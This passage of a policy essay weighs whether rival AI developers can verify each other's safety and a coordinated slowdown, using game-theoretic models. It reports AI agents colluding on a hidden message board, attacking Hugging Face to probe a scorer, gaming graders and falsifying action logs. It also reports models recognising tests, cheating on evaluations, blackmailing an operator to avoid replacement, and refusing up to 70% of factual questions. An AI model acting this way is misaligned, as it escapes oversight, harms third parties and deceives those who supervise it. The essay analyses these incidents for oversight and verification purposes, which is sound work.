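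Governments signed the treaty in September 1987, before there was firm proof. Scientists were still debating whether industry or nature had caused the ozone hole, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), which calls the hole a political trigger because it frightened the public in a way that a gradual decline never had. Strong evidence against chlorine compounds came almost immediately after the signing. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was also disappearing over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

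DuPont also had commercial reasons to support limits on CFCs. CFCs had become a low-profit business, and the company had already identified possible substitutes. Producers expected to charge five to ten times as much for these, but CFCs were such a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or an air conditioner that manufacturers could afford the change. No customer would switch while the old chemicals were on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes. In the model's terms, DuPont had little left to gain from racing, and mutual restraint was worth more than zero to it.

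The producers also distrusted each other. American limits on CFCs in aerosol sprays had earlier cost US companies about 20% of the world market, and DuPont backed the treaty only once American officials could assure it that European producers would gain no advantage. The Europeans suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, these restrictions made joining each country's best choice as long as others joined too.

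The ozone treaty shows that scientific uncertainty need not prevent effective action, as the environmental news site Dialogue Earth notes, but it had two things that the students in the laboratory lacked: an affordable alternative and a penalty for staying out. AI developers have no obvious alternative that would earn them as much as a more capable general model, so evidence of danger has to outweigh the full value of winning the race.

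### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The industry got very public evidence of danger in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test. The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and each was supposed to work in isolation. They mainly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI let in investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given unsolvable tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that scorer worked.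 Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task but took part anyway. Others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records the investigators assessed.

A rival can trust METR's report more than OpenAI's own account, but not completely. The investigators spent six days at the company and took no payment except free use of its models. They received more than a thousand unredacted records, far too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and could remove confidential information, although METR says that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies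 from inviting investigators in influenced some of its decisions about the report.

Whether the incident should raise everyone's estimate of p depends on how much of it was OpenAI's fault, and some of it clearly was. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that one of the company's teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet as early as late May. The company had not applied the safeguards that protect its public products to these tests. It also had not switched on the software that monitors agents' written reasoning, which it estimates would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could reduce the agents' tendency to attack computer systems during the test more than a hundredfold.

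But OpenAI's mistakes cannot explain similar behaviour elsewhere. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had disclosed comparable cases and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Though less dramatic, these cases are a better reason to revise p than the Hugging Face attack alone. They suggest that current training methods often produce agents that will break rules to get a high score. How far such agents get seems to depend much more on the company. A rival could reasonably conclude both that the technology is more dangerous than it had thought and that it could manage the danger better than OpenAI did.

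OpenAI and Anthropic both treated the incident as a sign of a problem that went beyond OpenAI. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and said that the risks "extend beyond OpenAI". That reading spreads the blame, so it is weak evidence of what the company believes. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had more to gain from blaming OpenAI alone, since his company could have presented itself as the safer alternative. He argued instead that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have caused catastrophic damage, and feared that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

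OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, though some other research was slowly resuming. It isolated its tests more tightly and required monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

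OpenAI showed real restraint by pausing without a promise from anyone else to do the same. But a company that has just lost control of its agents has good reason to stop and repair its defences even during a race, so the pause is weak evidence of how long OpenAI would hold back once the repairs were finished.

### Did the incident cause the September calls?

The incident cannot be the only cause, because Axios dates Anthropic's call for a coordinated way to pause AI development to 4 June, more than a month before the attack. Anthropic said then that it worried AI might soon build its own successors. Its model Claude was already writing more than 80% of the company's code. In April the company had also revealed that an unreleased model could find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades.

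In September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace, first AI's growing role in building new AI and then the incident. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin lists the hack among several causes of the change in public opinion. Others include an Anthropic report on users who had attempted research that could help make biological weapons, and accumulating warnings from scientists. The week before, a former Anthropic researcher had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

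The incident probably mattered most at OpenAI. According to Axios, Altman described it as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and he later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare. Anthropic already favoured a coordinated slowdown and seems to have needed less persuading, although the incident gave Amodei a concrete example of what he feared.

The incident did not persuade everyone who had heard about it. Mike Johnson still rejected a moratorium in September because of China, and Gao Wen still put development first in December. Both men could hold these positions and still think the incident important. Johnson could accept a higher p but expect China to race anyway, and under the model he should then want to race too.

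## Can a developer prove to a rival that its model is safe?

A developer may accept that the technology is dangerous and still believe that its own system is safe. To change a competitor's plans, it would have to prove this to the competitor. In the earlier example, a developer that put its own risk at 20% would stand aside only for a rival whose risk it believed to be below about 9%, so the rival's safety evidence would have to bring a sceptical developer's estimate below that level. The competitor's experts will be hard to convince, because they know how a model can be made to look safer than it is.

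### What a clean test record proves

Most safety evidence is behavioural, which means that testers put a model in many situations and record what it does. Suppose a model gets through 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean record would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. In general, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of clean trials:

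| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |

A model that has 100 million conversations a day and fails in one of every 1,000 will fail 100,000 times a day. Nearly all of those failures may be trivial, but a single failure by a powerful enough system might cause a catastrophe.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers run each of 100 scenarios 30 times, and the model nearly always reacts to a given scenario in the same way, the 3,000 runs count as only about 100 independent trials. The upper limit is then about 3%.

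The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test, and a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model recognises 95% of the 3,000 trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 150 show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, so a clean record limits its failure rate in real use to about 2%. If it recognises every test, the record sets no limit. A rival can't easily find out how many tests the model recognised, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

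Models also cheat on tests. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test. According to the security news site CyberScoop, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked unrelated systems and probed the scoring software. They did not acknowledge that they were cheating, and when a user challenged them, fewer than half said it was wrong. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers suspected training methods were the cause.

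These were tests of ability, and cheating on a test is different from recognising one. But both give a competitor reason to doubt a good result, because it may come from something other than the quality the testers wanted to measure.

A competitor also cares less about the rate of small failures than about whether the whole system is dangerous. Suppose the competitor thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous. If safe systems always pass a certain test, and 90% of dangerous ones also pass because they recognise it, a pass should lower the competitor's estimate only to 18%. To bring the estimate below 9%, the test would have to catch more than 60% of dangerous systems. Repeating the test thousands of times would add little, since a system that recognises it once will probably recognise it again. Nobody knows what share of dangerous systems today's tests would catch. Researchers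 can plant flaws in a model and see whether testers find them, but flaws that arise by accident during training may be harder to find.

### When rivals or outsiders do the testing

A competitor might trust safety tests more if it ran them itself. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's developer API, with some external safeguards relaxed so that they would not block the tests. Both companies published their results that August.

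Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as the Claude models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator who was about to replace them. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but less good at resisting some attempts to talk them out of their rules. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes.

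These results are more credible than a company's report on itself, particularly where Anthropic praised a competitor's model. But each company had designed its tests around its own models, so the comparisons were rough. The testers also saw only finished products, so they learned nothing about how the other company had trained them or about the unreleased models that would matter most in a race. The testers mostly listed faults, and neither company certified the other's models as safe.

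An outsider can give every company's models the same test. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. These are the three best results and the two worst:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
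| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A competitor could reasonably accept that Grok 4.7 cheats far more than Astra. It should give less weight to the gap between 4.1% and 8.0%, because a different set of 25 scenarios might reverse it. The two Google models also show why a good result for one system is weak evidence about its developer's next one.

Astra's low rate is encouraging, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face to get at a scorer five months earlier. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem, or it may have trained its models out of only the kinds of cheating that testers know how to look for. The tracker can't distinguish between these explanations. A public test also becomes less informative over time, because developers can practise for it.

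### What METR saw at Anthropic

An outsider working inside a company can examine how the company builds a model as well as how the model behaves. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, had unusually good access to Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its task was to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not to prove that Claude was aligned, but the work is a good guide to what a developer will show an outsider and how much of that the outsider can pass on.

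METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, staff numbers and its own use of AI, but could refuse individual requests. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked for nor received access to test the unreleased models itself.

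Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main analysis of test scores gave 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

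Through this access, METR learned something that a competitor could not have learned from Anthropic's publications. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. In the unredacted version, which METR read, Anthropic conceded that the true factor might be higher, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it, Brinsa reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe. METR also thought that the company might have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then.

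Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, although METR could disclose when Anthropic did so. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. He adds that someone looking only at public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up. A competitor repeating the analysis with public data might therefore reach a different answer and be unable to tell which was right.

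METR itself acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### Evidence that would also help the rival

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the company's safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Anthropic would want to keep trade secrets in any case, but its explanation is plausible. To check an estimate of how fast a company is improving its models, a rival needs to know how the company is improving them, and it could then copy those methods.

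Evidence about alignment creates a similar problem, because showing that a training method produces safe models means describing the method. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists training and computing power among the subjects that are too commercially sensitive to publish, and says that some safety information could help malicious actors. Openness between governments is riskier still, because it can weaken national security.

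Revealing secrets might still be worthwhile if it ended the race. In the earlier example, developer B could prove that its risk was 5%, while A put its own at 20%. If B minds losing as little as A does, its expected payoff is −0.73 from a race at even odds and +0.5 if A stands aside. Suppose the proof contains secrets that would raise A's chance of winning from 50% to 60% if A raced anyway. B's expected payoff from racing would fall to −0.98. B therefore gains 1.23 if the proof persuades A and loses 0.25 if it doesn't, so B should reveal the proof if it thinks the chance of persuading A is more than about one in six.

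The evidence Anthropic withheld would probably not have met even that low bar. Learning that a competitor has doubled its speed gives a developer no reason to stand aside and may give it a reason to hurry. A real proof of alignment would better justify revealing secrets, but publishing it would still reveal them to every competitor, including those that no proof would persuade.

A developer could show the evidence to a third party, which would tell rivals only its conclusion. This would reduce the risk of leaks but not remove it, because attackers could also steal the evidence from the third party. METR, a third-party evaluator, had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

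### Would a rival believe the evaluator?

Embedded evaluators are meant to be that third party. Amodei calls them the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable. He wants them to assess how companies train models as well as the finished products, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

In October Anthropic began giving six METR employees this kind of access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that they have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly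 whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms give METR more freedom than it had in its other work that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR (2026) discloses that when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic still had the broader right to remove anything non-public from the assessment of its research speed, even though that assessment appeared three weeks after the company announced the new terms. A competitor would need to read the conditions attached to each report before deciding how much weight to give it.

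Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question in the title with a flat no. The essay appeared in September, a month before Anthropic announced the new terms, and makes several separate objections:

- METR is too close to Anthropic. By its own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.
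- It depends on the same money. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a great deal. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.
- It is too small. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands.
- It has no power. A bank can't dismiss its regulator, but Anthropic can ask METR to leave.

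The ties and the money are good reasons for a rival to discount METR's conclusions. How much they matter depends on how likely the rival thinks METR would be to approve Anthropic regardless of what it found. In an earlier example, an inspection raised a rival's confidence that a developer was careful from 60% to 87%. If the rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the inspector passes everybody, its confidence rises only to 76%. If it puts that chance at 80%, its confidence barely rises, to 64%.

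METR's record suggests that the chance is well below 80%. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the company's use of a staff survey. In November it questioned whether Anthropic had been right about its early-warning threshold. But neither finding forced Anthropic to delay a product, so METR has not yet shown what it would do if the company had much more at stake. Money may be becoming less of a constraint, since METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That would pay for more staff, but it does not show whether the donors are independent of Anthropic.

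An evaluator such as METR can inform Anthropic's rivals even though, as Gyges rightly says, it could not stop Anthropic from doing something dangerous. If Anthropic sent METR away, competitors would notice and could assume that it had something to hide. This protection works less well against smaller acts of obstruction, such as steering evaluators away from one project. Six evaluators may not know what they haven't seen in a company of thousands, and if they reported no problems, a competitor could not tell whether they had found none or had looked in the wrong place.

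Adding more evaluators would help if they were independent of one another as well as of Anthropic. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A sceptical rival might trust Accenture less than METR, because Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI. Anthropic concedes that there are still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

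EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would reduce the need for trust, since a rival could choose a second evaluator to rerun them. Congress could also check METR's conclusions by subpoenaing the redacted evidence, a proposal Mowshowitz supports. That might satisfy an American rival, but a Chinese one would have little reason to trust Congress.

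### What a developer can show now

Specific failures are the easiest thing to demonstrate. A single record of an agent attacking a computer it should have left alone proves that such attacks happen, and a competitor's engineers can often reproduce the behaviour. Outsiders can also find faults in a company's defences fairly quickly. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research got similar results.

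Showing that a developer works carefully takes longer, but much of that work leaves records. An evaluator inside the company can check whether it isolates its tests, kept its monitoring software on and fixed the vulnerabilities that outsiders found. As with safety scores, a developer that refused to let anyone check these records would give its rivals reason to suspect the worst.

Alignment is harder to prove because the developer doesn't know whether its own model is aligned. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Even if it succeeded completely, METR would still have no way to establish how a model behaves when it is sure that nobody is watching. METR could tell a competitor that Anthropic had searched thoroughly and honestly for hidden faults, but to decide whether to slow down, the competitor would also need to know how many of them such a search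 misses.

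## Can rivals check that the others have slowed down?

Checking that a developer has slowed down doesn't require understanding its models. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short scientific briefing, points out that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models. It describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check instead.

Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. A few companies design them, a few factories make them, and the largest data centres that house them use as much electricity as a power station produces. Inspectors from each side can count the chips and read the electricity meters, and they should get the same numbers.

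A developer's chips and electricity show only how fast it could work. A company that has halted its research may own the same equipment as one working at full speed.

### Finding the chips

Most proposals start with each side declaring its chips and data centres. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) suggests that the other side could check the declaration against chipmakers' production and sales records, satellite pictures and electricity use. Inspectors can then visit the declared sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says they could start immediately by counting the chips and setting up cameras to make sure none leaves the building. Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits but require more engineering.

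These checks would miss chips that a country had hidden before the agreement began. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if China started diverting chips a year in advance, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its median estimate is equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to a reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A*. In the post, the group says its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and are still very uncertain.

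### Finding out what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors also need to know how a developer is using them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect secret data centres and unauthorised training runs. Some, such as satellite surveillance, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country, but inspecting a data centre from the inside requires the government's permission.

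To audit a training run, inspectors would compare its records with the code and data that both sides had agreed on, without having to repeat the whole run. Suppose a developer disguises a banned run as 1,000 ordinary jobs, and inspectors rerun a random 1% of all jobs to see whether they get the recorded results. The chance that their sample includes none of the disguised jobs is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. This works only if every job leaves a record that the developer cannot alter, and if the inspectors can recognise banned training.

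A cruder method is to slow down the connections between groups of chips. An update to a model with a trillion parameters is about a terabyte, which would take about 28 hours to send over a link that carries 10 megabytes a second. A chatbot's answer would take almost no time to send over the same link. Slow links would therefore severely slow ordinary training but barely affect customers. However, engineers have found ways to train models with far less communication, and it is unclear how well these would work on the largest models.

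Inspectors with enough access could audit training runs today, but devices that do the same without exposing a company's secrets are not ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and that existing hardware is enough for some agreements. Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, asks governments and AI companies to decide which facts they most want to check in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* attributes slow progress in the field partly to a shortage of people and the lack of a shared plan.

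### Asking the people who work there

AI Frontiers argues that a slowdown does not have to wait for new devices. Under its proposal for "whole-lab inspection", the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of computer use, walk around the data centres and question employees, but could not change anything.

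Interviews and whistleblowers can uncover things that leave no physical trace, such as an order to keep a project out of the records. A large project is also hard to keep secret because any employee might talk. If 500 people work on it and each has an independent 1% chance per year of telling someone, the chance that it stays secret for a year is below 1%. If managers choose people loyal enough to cut each person's chance of talking to 0.1%, it rises to about 61%. Employees are likely to be even more careful if talking to a foreign inspector could send them to prison, so a lack of leaks from a country that punishes them severely is weak evidence that it has slowed down.

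### When AI does the research

The hardest thing to check is research done by AI systems on chips the developer already has. Suppose an agreement bans new training runs but lets companies keep serving customers. Thousands of AI agents could then spend the pause working out better training methods. From outside, this would look the same as thousands of agents working for customers, because in both cases the chips are running a finished model. Slow connections would not stop the agents, since they mostly exchange text. The developer could save their discoveries for when the pause ends.

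Inspectors would need to see what the agents are working on. Amodo's list of things to verify includes whether the model a company uses for its own AI research has passed agreed tests. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors examine the jobs that use the most computing power, limit how long agents may work on their own, and monitor how much computing power the company uses internally. Small experiments could still escape notice, and a good idea may need very little computing power.

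METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up has a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, which gives some idea of how precisely outsiders can measure the pace of research. With similar access, inspectors could probably tell a standstill from a doubling of speed, but they could not tell whether a company was going 20% faster than it had promised. A full pause on AI-run research would therefore be easier to verify than a pacing commitment that allows some of it.

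### What verification has to achieve

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. In an assurance game, verification only has to produce that confidence.

In the earlier example with a 20% danger, a developer needed to be 44% sure that its rival had slowed down. Suppose it starts out 30% sure, and then inspectors who would catch half of all secret projects find nothing. Its confidence rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%, which is just enough. With a 12% danger, it needed to be 81% sure, so if it again started at 30%, the inspectors would have to catch about 90% of secret projects.

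Katzke and Futerman base their case for imperfect verification on this kind of reasoning. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If racing alone is worth 2 and being left behind is worth 0, a state should hold back when it is at least 11% sure of its rival. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which would make restraint best whatever the rival did and does not fit their text.)

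In a prisoner's dilemma, confidence alone does not deter cheating. Inspectors also have to discover a secret advance early enough for the rival to respond, and the rival has to be willing to do so.

### How much monitoring deters cheating?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out what a pause would need in the harder game. Two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to stop improving their AI while continuing their safety research. Each could secretly carry on. The payoffs, with the leader's first, are:

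| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

To get these numbers, Gan assumes that a country values survival at 1 and complete control of the technology at 4. In the model, each country gets half of that control unless one advances alone and the other doesn't respond, in which case the one that advances gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, if both pause, and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8, or 1.0, if both advance. If one advances alone, it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2, and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2, or 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries advance.

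Now suppose inspectors might discover a secret advance. If they do so in time, the other country restarts its own programme, and both end up in the open race. Compared with keeping the agreement, which is worth 2.5, a country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds (3.2) and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it in time (1.0). Because the loss is about twice the gain, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable. At that chance, the expected loss (0.32 × 1.5) and the expected gain (0.68 × 0.7) are both about 0.48.

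Inspectors have to reach that 32% within the response window, the time the other country has to detect and answer the advance before it loses its position. Let w be the length of the window in months, and let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a continuing secret advance. The chance that they miss it for the whole window is e^(−mw). Deterrence requires this to be no more than 1.5/2.2, or 68%, which gives a lower limit on monitoring:

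m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w

With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.032. At that minimum, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover an advance.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because each country has to want the agreement. In Gan's example, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, while the agreement otherwise raises it by 1.5 compared with the open race. Neither country will accept the agreement if m is above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating reaches this limit when the window is 6.89 months long. If the window is any shorter, deterring cheating takes more monitoring than either country will accept.

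A 32% chance of detection deters a government that weighs its options as the model assumes, but a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of success. A cautious country might insist on lowering that chance to 10% or less. With a 12-month window, that would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

### Why time runs out

During the pause, neither country's AI improves, so the follower stays the same distance behind. But Gan assumes that both keep installing chips, and that their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later in the pause can therefore use more chips to cover the same distance. The response window against the follower is the time it would need to catch up with the paused leader, and it shrinks:

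| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The open race is worth 1.0. At 24 months inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay them. The window reaches 6.89 months after 18.9 months, which is as long as cooperation can last in this example. Other assumptions give other dates:

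| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The other country needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| The other country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never possible |

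Matched safety research helps by making the pause itself safer. It cuts the chance of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries are then less tempted to cheat and willing to pay more for monitoring, and a window of 5.44 months is long enough.

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). But Bucknall and colleagues warn that some AI safety methods, such as training on human feedback, also make models more capable. Gan assumes that safety research never does this. If it did, it would help a cheat catch up, and the extra 6.6 months would shrink.

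With cheaper monitoring, the limit is 31.8 months because the countries have agreed to restart after 36 months. A programme that begins secretly after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarts, so the game no longer applies.

### What the dates depend on

Gan presents all these dates as illustrations, not forecasts, and says that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence. The direction of the effects is more reliable than the dates. If the other inputs stay fixed, growing computing power shortens the window, and cheaper monitoring or a faster response lets the agreement last longer.

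More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower that has the leader's computing power but is still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, so at the original monitoring cost the agreement could not start. If the two countries are equal in capability and computing power, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead is not enough to win. If a decisive lead takes a year's worth of progress, cooperation can last 12.4 months, but if six months' worth is enough, cooperation is never possible. The leading American companies are probably closer to each other than the United States is to China, so an agreement among them might need more monitoring, although their common government could impose one.

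The gain from successful cheating may also be smaller than it is in the model. A follower that secretly advances from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader is still first to reach AI that outperforms human experts in every field, because its research is faster once it restarts. Cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example for military use.

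Proof of danger makes restraint more attractive, but in this model it can also weaken deterrence, because a country that fears a race too much cannot credibly threaten to join one. After discovering a secret advance, a country gets a payoff of 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to restart is credible. Those payoffs assume that an open race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. If the risk were above 53%, the country would do better to wait, and its rival would know this. The game would become chicken, in which no amount of monitoring deters a cheat. When Gan uses the risks from the paper's own simulation, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is possible from then until month 10.4.

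Gan also assumes that inspectors never report an advance that is not happening. If they raised a false alarm in 2% of months, the chance of at least one within two years would be 38%, and each could restart the race.

### Deterrence still needs trust

In Gan's game, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when monitoring is strong enough to deter cheating. A country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too, since it gets 1.0 in an open race and might get only 0.6 if it waits. Such monitoring therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which the countries also need to trust each other.

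With Gan's payoffs, the trust they need falls quickly as detection improves:

| Chance of discovering a secret advance in time | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 32% | 100% |
| 40% | 57% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 7% |

If the chance of detection is 32%, a country that is certain its rival will comply does equally well by cheating or complying, so any doubt makes racing the better choice. The most monitoring that the countries would pay for at the start gives a 49% chance of detection, and each then needs to be only about 36% confident that its rival will comply. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that imperfect verification can be enough therefore also holds in this prisoner's dilemma, but only if inspectors catch cheats well before they win and the victim then responds.

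### Why arms control is rare
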